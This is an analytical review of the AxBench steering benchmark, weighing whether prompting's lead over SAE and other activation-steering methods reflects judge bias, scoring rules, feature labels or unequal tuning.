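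Trade-off curves have a weakness too. Each point is an average over responses, so it can't show whether the concept and the quality occur together. A method whose responses are half (0, 2, 2) and half (2, 0, 2) averages 1 for concept and 1 for quality. So does a method whose responses are half (2, 2, 2) and half (0, 0, 0), but only the second produces any usable responses. Reporting the share of responses with no zero at each point would make the curve more informative.

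Most studies eventually have to pick one steering strength. For its tests of resistance to hostile prompts, *Steerable by Design* uses the strength with the highest harmonic mean of concept and fluency. This leaves out relevance, so a fluent passage about picnics would count as a success even if the question was about natural selection. The choice makes some sense there, because the tests measure whether an attacker can remove the concept, but it may select stronger steering than AxBench would.

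### Is the rule about zeros a bias?

The rule is close to right for someone who needs each response to be usable. It also applies equally to every method. If steering loses more under it, that is because steered responses get more zeros, and the gap is real where those zeros are correct.

The case is weaker for the concept rating than for the other two. A company that wants its chatbot to sound a little warmer would hardly mind if one answer in five came out neutral, but would mind a lot if one in five were unreadable. AxBench gives both failures a 0. Wu and colleagues select the steering factor by this score, which therefore treats the harmless failures of weak steering the same as the harmful failures of strong steering. Such a company would want a milder factor than AxBench selects, and might think better of steering at that setting.

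Researchers who study the model's internals may want to ignore the combined score. Jørgensen and Hansen use it to compare steering methods, but they use only the concept score to test whether their labels for SAE features are correct, because the combined score also depends on the model's general abilities. If steering with a feature fills the text with baseball, that shows the feature concerns baseball, even if the text is bad.

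The harmonic mean is still a defensible choice for comparing practical control methods, but it makes the results unusually sensitive to false zeros. The judge often has to decide whether a faint allusion to the concept counts as "minimally" present or absent. If it wrongly gives a 0 for the concept to a response that deserved (1, 2, 2), the response loses 1.5 points, three times what a response that deserved (2, 2, 2) loses when one score is wrongly marked 1. That single false zero lowers the concept's average over five responses by 0.3.

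## Do the judges treat prompted and steered text alike?

If gpt-4o-mini gives zeros to responses that deserve better, prompting benefits only if this happens more often to steered text. Suppose the judge wrongly gave a zero to one deserving response in five, whichever method produced it. Correcting the mistakes would raise every method's score by a quarter, and prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 would grow from 0.445 to 0.556. To find out whether the judge makes this mistake more often on steered text, people have to rate the same responses.

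### The human check of AxBench's judge

Yang and colleagues describe one such comparison for AxBench's judge in an appendix. Five people each scored 30 generations from six methods applied to Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. The Pearson correlation (1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together, 0 if they have no linear relationship) was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the judge and the people. Yang and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, and they cite this to support their own use of the judge.

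They don't name the six methods, so prompting may not have been one of them. They also don't specify whether the correlation is for the overall score or one of the three ratings.

Whether 0.58 is good depends on how it was calculated. If it is the average of the judge's correlations with each person, the judge did as well as a sixth person would have. If it is the judge's correlation with the five people's average ratings, the judge did worse than a sixth person would have. Averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings, so if individuals correlate at 0.57 with each other, a sixth person should correlate at about 0.70 with the average of the other five. Either way, the sample is only 30 texts, which gives 0.58 a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

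Even a precise correlation would be weak evidence about how judges treat prompted text, because it pools the texts from all methods. A judge can be good at telling strong responses from weak ones and still consistently score one method too low.

Imagine that the judge matches people exactly on five methods but gives every response from the sixth 0.445 points less than people do, which is enough to produce the whole gap between prompting and ReFT-r1. If the methods are really equally good, the pooled correlation is

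r = σ / √(σ² + δ²*q*(1 − *q*))

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores, δ is the unfair deduction and *q* is the share of texts that suffer it. With σ at 0.7, which is plausible for scores between 0 and 2, and *q* at one sixth, the correlation is still 0.97. Ordinary disagreement between raters lowers a correlation far more than that, so nobody could detect the bias from the correlation alone.

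The bias could even raise the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's ratings if people think one method is slightly worse and the judge exaggerates the difference.

### What would reveal a bias

Subtracting the human score from the judge's score for each response, then averaging the differences separately for each method, shows whether the judge favors one method. If the average difference is −0.1 for prompted responses and −0.4 for steered ones, the judge underrates steered responses by 0.3 points more than prompted ones. The human raters shouldn't know which method produced each response, and for each rating they should see only what the judge is given.

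A judge may be harsher on mediocre text than on good text, whichever method produced it. A method that produces more mediocre text would then have a larger average difference between the judge's ratings and people's, even if the judge treats the methods alike. To rule this out, the analysis has to compare prompted and steered responses that people rated similarly.

Thirty texts are too few to show whether the judge favors one method over another. An even split over six methods would give five texts per method. If the difference between judge and human scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the estimated bias between two methods is then uncertain by about 0.9 points in either direction, which is twice the gap between prompting and ReFT-r1. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.2 points would take almost 100 texts per method.

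The human study in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* comes closer to this design because it reports both human and judge scores for each method. The gap between its two best methods, neither of which is prompting, changed by 0.16 when people did the scoring instead of the judge. That change is about a third of prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 in AxBench, though sampling noise may account for some of it.

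Jørgensen and Hansen ran a trial with Danish bachelor students in a university course in the autumn of 2025 to see whether the judge, gpt-4o-mini, favored some steering methods more than people would. The students tended to give some higher scores than the judge did, but the trial produced no clear evidence of a bias. Jørgensen and Hansen give no figures and suggest a more thorough study because the sample was small. The trial suggests that the judge may be stricter than people, but gives no reason to think it is fair or unfair between methods.

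### False zeros in steered responses

While inspecting their results, Jørgensen and Hansen also found several responses that matched or nearly matched the concept but still received a 0 for it. They print four, all from steering with SAE features. The last column in the table, calculated from the printed ratings, shows what each response would have scored with a 2 for the concept.

| Response | Concept | Instruct | Fluency | Overall score with a concept rating of 2 |
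| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A house drawn out of the word "hypertrophy", for the concept "training" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A calculation of a restaurant tip, full of gold, silver and bronze medals | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An explanation of "The chicken is ready to eat" that brings in a hungry horse, for "cavalry" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| A code block with a comment in Spanish, for "Spain" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

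Hypertrophy is the growth of muscle through exercise, so the first response fits the concept if "training" means physical training. The judge saw only the word, which could as easily refer to staff training or machine learning. The response about the horse is also borderline, since a horse waiting for its dinner has little to do with mounted soldiers. For "Spain", the judge had to decide whether writing in Spanish counts as referring to the country. People might disagree about that too, although Jørgensen and Hansen found that steering toward a country often made the model switch to the local language.

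In three of the four cases, correcting the concept rating wouldn't change the overall score, because another rating is also 0. Two of those responses are close to unreadable. In the Spanish example, the other zero is for relevance, which also looks wrong. The instruction asked for a Markdown code block containing an example of another code block, and the model wrote a code block, so the response should get at least a 1 for being on topic.

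These four were chosen because they looked like failures. A second set of seven responses is more informative because Jørgensen and Hansen picked them at random, though they chose a steering strength that would have a visible effect.

| Concept | Response | Concept rating | Instruct | Fluency | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Sights in Beijing, for a question about Alabama | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
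| Poster | A concert review full of posters | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Alcohol | French for "good evening", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Dinosaur | Dinosaur names for a YouTube channel about graduate school | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Ornithology | Walt Disney's early life as a small bird | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Formula 1 | Song lyrics about pole position and the starting grid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
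| Equipment | Advice on shoes for eco-friendly holidays | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The zero for ornithology is hard to defend. In the response, Disney has thrushes for parents and grows up among finches and sparrows. With a concept rating of 1 or 2, the response would have scored 1.0 or 1.2 overall. The zero for equipment is probably correct, since few people would call ordinary shoes equipment, and the feature may be mislabeled. The Beijing response could arguably have received a 1 for relevance, because it is at least about places to visit.

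All seven responses received a 1 for fluency. Some deserve it, such as the garbled song lyrics, but the answer about "good evening" is two short, correct paragraphs, and the advice on shoes has no obvious mistakes. The judge's instructions mention awkward transitions, so it may have marked down the "good evening" answer for its abrupt change of subject. If all seven had received a 2 for fluency, their average overall score would have risen from 0.71 to 0.91.

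So the judge is probably too strict with some steered responses, but this would favor prompting only if the judge were more lenient with prompted ones. Jørgensen and Hansen print no prompted responses, so readers can't check. They also call the judge GPT-4o when describing the benchmark and GPT-4o-mini when discussing the student trial, so it is unclear which model made these errors.

### Do false zeros fall mainly on steered text?

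The judges might favor prompted text if they look for the concept's label. The prompting baseline includes that label in its prompt, so the model can repeat it in its answer. A steering vector makes the model more likely to write words associated with the concept, which may not include the label. A judge could then recognize the concept in a response that mentions ornithology but miss it in one about finches and thrushes.

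The training data may make this worse. Yang and colleagues print the prompt they adopted from AxBench for generating example responses that contain the concept. It includes an instruction to avoid copying words from the concept's definition if possible. Methods that train on these examples, such as ReFT-r1, LoRA and LoReFT, therefore learn from text that often shows the concept without naming it.

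But if the judge regularly missed such text, all of these methods should get low concept scores, and they don't. Yang and colleagues report how much each method raised the concept score and lowered relevance and fluency, compared with the unsteered model. The figures below are for English instructions on Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, with gpt-4o-mini as the judge.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss in instruct score | Loss in fluency score |
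| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

LoReFT and LoRA learn from the same kind of word-avoiding examples as ReFT-r1, yet both gained more on the concept score than prompting did. The judge can therefore recognize a concept in the output of methods that never receive the label in words, though it may still score that output too low. Either ReFT-r1's lower score has some other cause, or the judge misses concepts specifically in ReFT-r1's text.

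Jørgensen and Hansen's results for SAEs support the same conclusion. After they relabelled the features, the difference in concept scores between steered and prompted responses mostly disappeared. If the judge couldn't recognize concepts in SAE-steered text, the difference would have remained. However, the new labels are short, common words, and the judge may have more trouble with the long descriptions in AxBench.

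A handful of printed examples is too few to determine how the errors divide between prompted and steered responses. Prompted responses can also express a concept indirectly, especially for labels such as "positive sentiments", where the model may supply only a cheerful tone. The evidence lacks a count of false zeros in random samples of prompted and steered responses.

### How large the error would have to be

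Without that count, we can still work out how many false zeros it would take to produce the published gaps. Suppose that all the methods really were equally good and that prompting suffered no false zeros. The deserved score would then be prompting's 1.075 for every method, on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. If the judge wrongly gives a zero to a share *e* of a method's deserving responses, and is equally likely to do so for excellent and mediocre ones, then

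published score = 1.075 × (1 − *e*)

For ReFT-r1, *e* is 1 − 0.630/1.075, or 41%. The table gives *e* for each method and the result of a smaller error, in which the judge gives a zero to 20% of the method's responses that deserve a higher score and to none of prompting's.

| Method | Published score | False zeros needed to explain the whole gap | Corrected score if 20% are false zeros | Remaining gap to prompting |
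| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 41% | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| DiffMean | 0.322 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 82% | 0.24 | 0.84 |

A false-zero rate of 20% would explain about a third of prompting's lead over ReFT-r1 but only a twentieth of its lead over the SAE. The correction is proportional to the published score, so it adds little to the score of a method that rarely succeeds.

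The required rates are higher if the judge also wrongly gives zeros to prompted responses. If it does so for 10% of the prompted responses that deserve a nonzero score, it would have to do so for 47% of ReFT-r1's, 73% of DiffMean's and 84% of the SAE's.

Leniency toward prompting could produce the same gaps. For prompting to be actually no better than ReFT-r1, 41% of the prompted responses that now score above 0 would have to deserve a zero, again assuming that good and mediocre scores are equally affected. Each of those responses would have to lack the concept, relevance or fluency that the judge credited it with.

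The random examples from Jørgensen and Hansen give a rough idea of how often the judge wrongly gives a 0. On a strict reading, five of the seven responses deserved a score above 0, and the judge gave one of those five a 0. If we count all three zeros as mistakes, the rate is three in seven, or 43%. Such a small sample is compatible with the 41% that ReFT-r1 would need. It fits the 82% for the SAE badly, because at that rate seven responses would include three or fewer false zeros only about 2% of the time. But these responses come from relabelled features at hand-picked strengths, so the rate in AxBench's own SAE responses could be different.

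Confusing ratings of 1 and 2 matters less, because correcting these mistakes can at most double a method's score, to 0.38 for the SAE and 0.64 for DiffMean. Both would still be far below prompting.

ReFT-r1 is a closer case. If the judge had wrongly given each of its successful responses a 1 instead of a 2 for fluency, correcting this would raise its score to at most 0.84. Also correcting for a false-zero rate of 20% would bring it to 1.05, almost level with prompting. This would require both errors, with the fluency error as large as possible and neither affecting prompting, which is unlikely. Smaller versions of both errors could still account for a substantial part of prompting's lead.

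Reading a random sample of responses that scored 0 could test this. If false zeros are the explanation and successful responses average 1.5, about half of ReFT-r1's zeros must be mistakes, along with about two thirds of DiffMean's and the SAE's. Finding only a few mistakes in a sample of 50 of the SAE's zeros could be enough to reject the explanation.

### Which way the usual biases would push

People who use language models as judges worry mainly that a judge will give higher scores to text that is from its own model family, long, polished or predictable, but not all of these biases favor prompting.

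If gpt-4o-mini prefers its own model family, that preference would more plausibly help the methods that train on its responses than help prompting. The steering prompt it writes may include a few examples for Gemma to imitate, but these influence style less than training does.

DiffMean may also pick up some of gpt-4o-mini's style. Wu and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini to generate the texts with the concept, but used the Gemma model they planned to steer to generate the texts without it. DiffMean subtracts the average activation on the second set from the average on the first, so the result probably contains some of the difference in style between the two models as well as the concept. Adding it to Gemma's activations would push Gemma toward gpt-4o-mini's style. SAE features have no such connection to gpt-4o-mini, so this bias should affect them about as little as it affects prompting.

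Yang and colleagues' experiment largely removes the issue, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote both the steering prompts and the training examples, while gpt-4o-mini remained the judge. Prompting still had a higher concept score than ReFT-r1 and lost less relevance and fluency. They also changed other parts of the procedure, so a comparison with AxBench can't show how much, if at all, the judge's preference for its own style mattered.

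A preference for longer responses can have little effect on the scores, because responses are limited to 128 tokens and the judge never compares a long one with a short one. A longer response has more chances to mention the concept, which would help prompting if steering made the model stop early. But strong steering can also make the model repeat itself until it reaches the limit.

The effect of style depends on which methods we compare. Prompted Gemma writes in its usual manner, with headings, bold type and bullet points. ReFT-r1 and LoRA learn from examples that were requested in plain text, so they may use less formatting. A judge that gives higher scores to organized layouts would then favor prompting over these two methods. It would not favor prompting much over an SAE, whose steered responses often keep Gemma's headings and lists, as the passages about Beijing and Walt Disney do.

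The most plausible bias in favor of prompting is a preference for predictable text. A judge model may give better ratings to text that it assigns a high probability. A prompted model generates words in the normal way, so another chat model would probably assign most of them a high probability. Steering makes the model produce words that it would otherwise have avoided, so the judge is likely to assign the text a lower probability, even when a person would have no trouble reading it.

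This could explain the run of 1s for fluency in Jørgensen and Hansen's random examples. But strange text is often worse, and people might also give it low scores. Separating the bias from a real difference in quality requires comparing the judges' scores on responses that people find equally fluent.

If the bias is limited to fluency and doesn't produce zeros, then by the calculation above it could lower ReFT-r1's score from 0.84 to the published 0.630 at most. The effect could be larger if an unusual way of expressing a concept also made the judge overlook the concept. The instruction to ignore fluency when rating the concept should prevent this, but it may not fully work.

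### Testing with another judge, or with none

Having several other models judge the same responses would be cheaper than a large human study. If models from different companies all rank prompting first by a similar margin, a preference peculiar to gpt-4o-mini can't be the cause of prompting's lead. The models might still share a bias, such as one toward predictable text, so their agreement wouldn't replace human ratings.

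The evaluations with other judges in *Steerable by Design* and *MAxBench* don't answer this question. They also used different responses, so we can't tell whether the judges or the responses changed the scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen have published all their model's generations, so other researchers could rate them again without running any steering experiments. They also suggest giving the judge a few sample ratings, since it currently gets detailed instructions but no examples. These might teach it that a text about finches counts as ornithology. The samples would need to include both prompted and steered text, since examples of only one kind could introduce a new bias.

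A new judge's scores might also select different steering factors from those that gpt-4o-mini's scores selected. If gpt-4o-mini misses subtle expressions of a concept, its scores will favor a factor high enough to make the concept blatant, even if the prose is somewhat worse. A better judge would then be rating worse responses than steering could have produced. To test steering fairly, the new judge should rate the responses at every factor, and those ratings should be used to select the factor again.

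Some tests don't rate prose. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, steered models to judge which concepts in a set of three were more alike, either in size or in kind, and compared the models' judgments with people's. Prompting did better than the other methods, both in steering models to the intended similarity and in matching human judgments.

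A model's choice between concepts can be scored without rating fluency or concept presence, so none of the biases above can explain that result. But the study tests a different skill, since "Compare these by size" is easy to put into a prompt and the model doesn't have to work an unrelated concept into a readable answer. The study supports the idea that prompting has real strengths, but it doesn't show how many of the zeros in AxBench are false.

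## Does the choice of concepts handicap steering?

A judge can only compare a response with the concept label it receives. If an SAE feature makes the model write about something other than what the label describes, even a perfect judge will give the response a 0 for the concept. How often this happens depends on how the labels were produced.

### Where the labels come from

Wu and colleagues downloaded the concept list in November 2024 from Neuronpedia, which had labels for the features in GemmaScope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. For most of these features, gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-4o-mini had written the label based on the texts that activate the feature most strongly, without any information about what steering with the feature does.

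Wu and colleagues chose this list to make the comparison fair to SAEs, since each concept comes with a feature that should represent it. If they had instead asked people what concepts they wanted in a chatbot's answers, the SAEs might have had no feature for some of them, whereas a prompt can be written for any concept.

It is much easier to picture a steered answer for some labels than for others. An explanation of natural selection could include "References to rental services and associated equipment" by comparing a hermit crab's shell to a rented flat. "Terms related to root in mathematical contexts" is harder to fit in, but it is clear what would count. "Statements about the nature and condition of entities" covers nearly every factual sentence in English, including "finches are birds".

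A label this vague may put the SAE at a disadvantage. Gpt-4o-mini interprets the label both when it writes the steering prompt and when it judges the response. If it interprets the label the same way both times, the prompt describes what the response will be judged on. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean get some of the same benefit because gpt-4o-mini also wrote their example texts. The SAE feature gets none because it was not fitted to the label.

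Wu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They note that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words or symbols and miss more abstract concepts, and that the limits of automatic labelling partly explain the poor SAE scores.

Labels can also overlap. A larger list that Wu and colleagues released has one feature for "error messages related to system calls and file operations" and another for "references to errors and warnings, especially related to file or access issues". A response about a missing file would fit both labels. So the feature a label came from may not be the best one for steering toward that label.

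### Code concepts and general instructions

Roughly a third of the concepts concern code or mathematics. Wu and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini sort the labels into three genres, with these results.

| Setting | Text | Code | Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 66.4% | 24.4% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 71.6% | 21.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 66.8% | 25.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 63.4% | 28.2% | 8.4% |

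The test instructions come from Alpaca-Eval whatever the concept's genre, so a model may have to work C++ syntax into an explanation of natural selection. A prompted model can write its normal explanation and add a few lines of code that define a finch. A steering vector pushes toward code at every token, including those that explain heredity.

The trained methods have a further difficulty because their example texts answer instructions that match the concept's genre, such as Python exercises for code concepts and school word problems for mathematical ones. ReFT-r1 therefore learns to produce C++ syntax in answers to programming tasks, but the benchmark tests it mostly on questions about other subjects.

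For a code concept, DiffMean probably picks up a general push toward code as well as the specific concept, because it subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. All the texts with the concept answer coding instructions, while only about 15% of the texts without it do. Adding the resulting vector to the activations would tend to turn an essay into a program.

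This mismatch probably lowers steering's scores somewhat, but it can't account for all of prompting's lead. Suppose that on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 every steering method scored 0 on all the code and math concepts, which is very unlikely, and that prompting did equally well on every genre. On the text concepts alone, ReFT-r1 would then average 0.94 (its overall score of 0.630 divided by 0.668, the share of concepts that are text), DiffMean 0.48 and the SAE 0.29. All three would still be below prompting's 1.075.

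### What activates a feature and what it causes

A label can accurately describe the texts that activate a feature and still be wrong about the feature's effect on the model's writing. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. The two topics are related, since people speak of trade wars and bidding wars, but "competition in business" would be a poor description of the feature's effect in steering.

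To find out how common this is, Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Neuronpedia's labels on features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B. They amplified each feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two other features picked at random. They gave gpt-4o-mini the label and the three sets of texts and asked which set matched the label. For SAE features from the model's main stream of activations, the kind AxBench uses, gpt-4o-mini chose correctly 49% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

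If gpt-4o-mini always chose correctly when the label visibly matched the text and guessed otherwise, the label matched for only about 24% of the features. The other 76% don't necessarily have wrong labels, because some features may have no describable effect, and the texts, at most 25 tokens long, may have been too short to show one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues had new labels written from the tokens that each feature's direction promotes, the success rate rose to 56.5%. By the same arithmetic, the new labels matched for 35% of the features, so gpt-4o-mini still couldn't recognize the effect of most features from their labels.

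A feature's effect can also change with the steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that activates on disclaimers in which the model says it is an AI. At a moderate negative strength, the model stopped giving these disclaimers and spoke as a collective "we". In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, steering a similar feature at one positive strength made the model sound like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent.

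No single label can describe such a feature at every strength, and AxBench tests 14 steering factors against the same label. It is unclear how common these switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other switch that left the text coherent, because steering strong enough to change the style had already damaged the text.

In AxBench, a wrong label puts the SAE at a disadvantage to prompting. Suppose the finance feature is labeled "competition in business", but steering with it makes the model write about war. The judge still checks the output for business. The prompting baseline is an instruction to write about business, so it is unaffected by whether the label describes any feature.

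Mislabelled features don't affect DiffMean and ReFT-r1, which are trained on example texts that gpt-4o-mini wrote to fit the label. For the business label, their training would aim for a direction that represents business, whatever the SAE feature represents. Wrong labels therefore can't explain why these two methods trail prompting. DiffMean's average score is also much closer to the SAE's than to prompting's, so aiming at the right concept is not enough for a good score.

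### Choosing features by what activates them

Wu and colleagues tried to make up for bad labels with a variant called SAE-A. They set aside the feature that the label came from and searched the SAE for a better one. They took each feature's highest activation on each training text and measured how well this separated the texts with the concept from those without it. They used the feature that separated them best as the steering vector.

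| Setting | Detection, SAE | Detection, SAE-A | Steering, SAE | Steering, SAE-A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.735 | 0.924 | 0.177 | 0.166 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.755 | 0.911 | 0.151 | 0.132 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.631 | 0.924 | 0.191 | 0.186 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.659 | 0.907 | 0.140 | 0.143 |

The detection columns give the AUROC on new texts. The original features detect the concepts poorly, especially on the larger model, which suggests that many labels are inaccurate or too loose even about what activates the feature. The reselected features detect the concepts nearly as well as DiffMean, but they steer no better than the original features, and slightly worse in three of the four settings.

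SAE-A corrects only the match between the concept and what activates the feature, so its results don't show that labels are irrelevant or that SAE directions are bad for steering. If what activates a feature often differs from how it affects the output, a feature that is excellent at recognizing texts about business may still make the model write about war. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a similar result across several steering methods and tasks, where the features whose activations were most closely associated with a behavior were not the best for producing it.

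### Choosing features by what they cause

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, selected features by their effect instead. They begin with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most, which they find by passing the direction through the model's output layer. Then they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that now ranks highest as a candidate for the next word. If it has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens, they calculate

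(1 − *r*/|*V*|) × *p*

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. The result is the feature's output score, which is high if amplifying the feature makes the model write the words that its direction points to.

One feature with an output score near 0 activates on the word "primary". Under strong steering, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if continuing from "primary". A label that mentioned the word "primary" would correctly describe what activates this feature, but a judge would find little sign of it in the steered text. Another feature, with an output score of 0.81, promotes the word "hair". When steered with it, the model completed "She saw a" as a readable sentence about a girl in a crowd with messy hair.

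Arad and colleagues then took AxBench's 1,000 pairs of concept and feature for Gemma-2-9B and dropped the ones with low output scores.

| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| AxBench's published SAE score | 0.191 | 0.140 |

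They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true if one compares their scores under the strictest filter with the published scores. But before filtering, their scores were already 1.5 times the published ones at layer 20 and 2.8 times at layer 31. The filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31.

The rest of the increase must come from other changes. Arad and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge. They kept Alpaca-Eval for the code concepts, but tested the text concepts on another set of general instructions and the mathematical concepts on school word problems, where mathematics is easier to fit in. They also averaged each of the three ratings over a concept's responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages. If half the responses are rated (0, 2, 2) and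 half (2, 0, 2), averaging first gives 1.2 and AxBench's method gives 0. Averaging first never lowers a score, and it most helps methods whose ratings vary widely between responses.

Some of these changes would raise prompting's score too, so the filtered 0.546 isn't directly comparable to prompting's published 1.075 or ReFT-r1's 0.630. The rise within the table is better evidence, because the judge and the scoring stay the same from row to row. It suggests that features with little effect on the output lower the SAE's average, at least at layer 20.

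### Relabelling features from human tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels as well as the features. They used tagged posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and the tags are short words like "baseball". For each feature, they computed the share of tokens in each post on which it was active and checked how well a high share predicted each tag.

They measured the agreement with an F1 score, adjusted as if only one post in a thousand carried the tag. This adjustment heavily penalizes features that are also active on posts without the tag. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs from each forum.

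Jørgensen and Hansen ran the steering test on Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32, with 20 Alpaca-Eval instructions for each pair. As a control, they tested 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels. These scored about as badly as the SAE features in AxBench, so the improvement comes from the choice of features and labels, not from some other change in how they ran the benchmark.

With the new labels, several forums gave SAE scores about equal to LoRA's reference score, which is about 0.6 for this model. But prompting improved too and kept its overall lead. If wrong labels had been the only problem with the original list, replacing them would have raised only the SAE's score. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. A request for text about baseball is easier to meet than one for statements about the condition of entities.

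The new labels nearly closed the gap in concept score, so most of prompting's remaining lead must come from relevance and fluency, or from steered responses that contain the concept but fail on something else. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

The new labels weren't the only cause of the improvement. In another test, Jørgensen and Hansen restored the selected features' old Neuronpedia labels, and the features still steered better than random ones. The pipeline evidently also finds features that are good for steering. Leaving out the filter on the output score made only a modest difference.

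That is surprising, because without this filter the pipeline selects features by what activates them, as SAE-A does without success. At least two differences could explain this. SAE-A selects features by their single highest activation in a text, so it can pick one that responds to one telltale word, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen favor features that are active through much of a post. SAE-A also has to pick a feature for every concept, even if none fits. Jørgensen and Hansen can drop concepts without a good match, and they keep at most 550 pairs per layer from an SAE with about 131,000 features.

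The published DiffMean score is another reason to think the new concepts are easier. DiffMean never had a problem with wrong labels, yet it scored 0.322 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, and the relabelled SAE features scored nearly twice as much. Either a well-chosen SAE feature is a far better steering direction than a difference of means, or tags like "baseball" are far easier targets than AxBench's labels. Jørgensen and Hansen took the DiffMean and ReFT-r1 scores from AxBench instead of running these methods on the new concepts, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

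It is also uncertain how far the result extends to other models. Jørgensen and Hansen tried the same approach on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a different collection of SAEs, but did not manage to steer it well.

### Any concept, or concepts that suit the method?

Both of these attempts to improve SAE steering use properties of the SAE features to decide which concepts to test. One can object that this changes the question, because AxBench tests a method on concepts that somebody else picked, while a filtered list tests it on concepts it is good at.

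Arad and colleagues' filter removes concepts without altering any response, so the average over all the concepts at layer 20 is 0.293 with or without it. At its strictest, the filter kept at most 54% of the concepts, because if it had kept more, their scores alone would have brought the overall average above 0.293. Someone who needs a particular concept from the list therefore has at least a 46% chance that the filter has removed it. The share removed may be higher, since a threshold of only 0.01 removed about 60% of randomly chosen features in an earlier test.

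Filtering features by output score can be defended because the score doesn't depend on the judge's ratings or the responses under test. It takes about six seconds per feature to compute, so a user can find out in advance which features are likely to work. Nobody would knowingly steer with a feature that does nothing, so an average that includes such features is a poor measure of what an informed user could achieve. But a user who wants a specific concept still needs a feature that produces it. A fairer test would keep all 500 concepts and search for the feature whose effect best matches each label, much as SAE-A searches for the feature that best detects each concept.

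However the concepts are selected, prompting has to be tested on the same ones. Jørgensen and Hansen did this, and prompting still scored higher. Arad and colleagues instead compared the filtered SAE scores with prompting's average on the full list. The features that pass their filter strongly promote particular words, so the concepts that remain are probably more concrete than the rest and easier to ask for in a prompt.

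AxBench's results suggest that filtering alone would rarely put the SAE ahead. On Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, prompting's win rate of 97.6% means the SAE outscored it on at most 12 of the 500 concepts. At layer 31 it did so on at most 4, and on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, where prompting is weaker, on at most 50. Some of these wins are probably luck, since each concept's score rests on five responses. A filter would have to discard nearly all the other concepts to bring the SAE level with prompting. But these numbers cover only the features that Wu and colleagues tested, and another feature might do better on the same concept.

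## Are prompting and steering prepared on equal terms?

Even with a fair judge and accurate labels, one method could have an advantage because the experimenters prepared it better. Prompting needs little preparation in AxBench, where gpt-4o-mini writes a prompt for each concept. A steering method needs a direction, usually derived from 144 example texts, and then a strength at which to apply it.

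### Choosing the steering factor

To find the steering strength, Wu and colleagues draw ten Alpaca-Eval instructions for each concept and have the steered model answer each one at 14 factors. They select the factor with the highest overall score on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. They therefore tune each steering method on 70 responses per concept, all rated by the judge. Prompting has no factor to vary, so they do no such tuning for it and score one generation at random instead of the best of several.

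In principle this helps steering, which can adapt to each concept and to what the judge scores highly, since the same judge gives the final score.

Jørgensen and Hansen probably misread how AxBench chooses the factor. They write that it uses one factor for all features, and they present their own choice of a separate strength for each feature as a departure. But Wu and colleagues state that they choose the factor independently for every concept. They also plot the distribution of the chosen factors for each method, which would be pointless if each method had only one.

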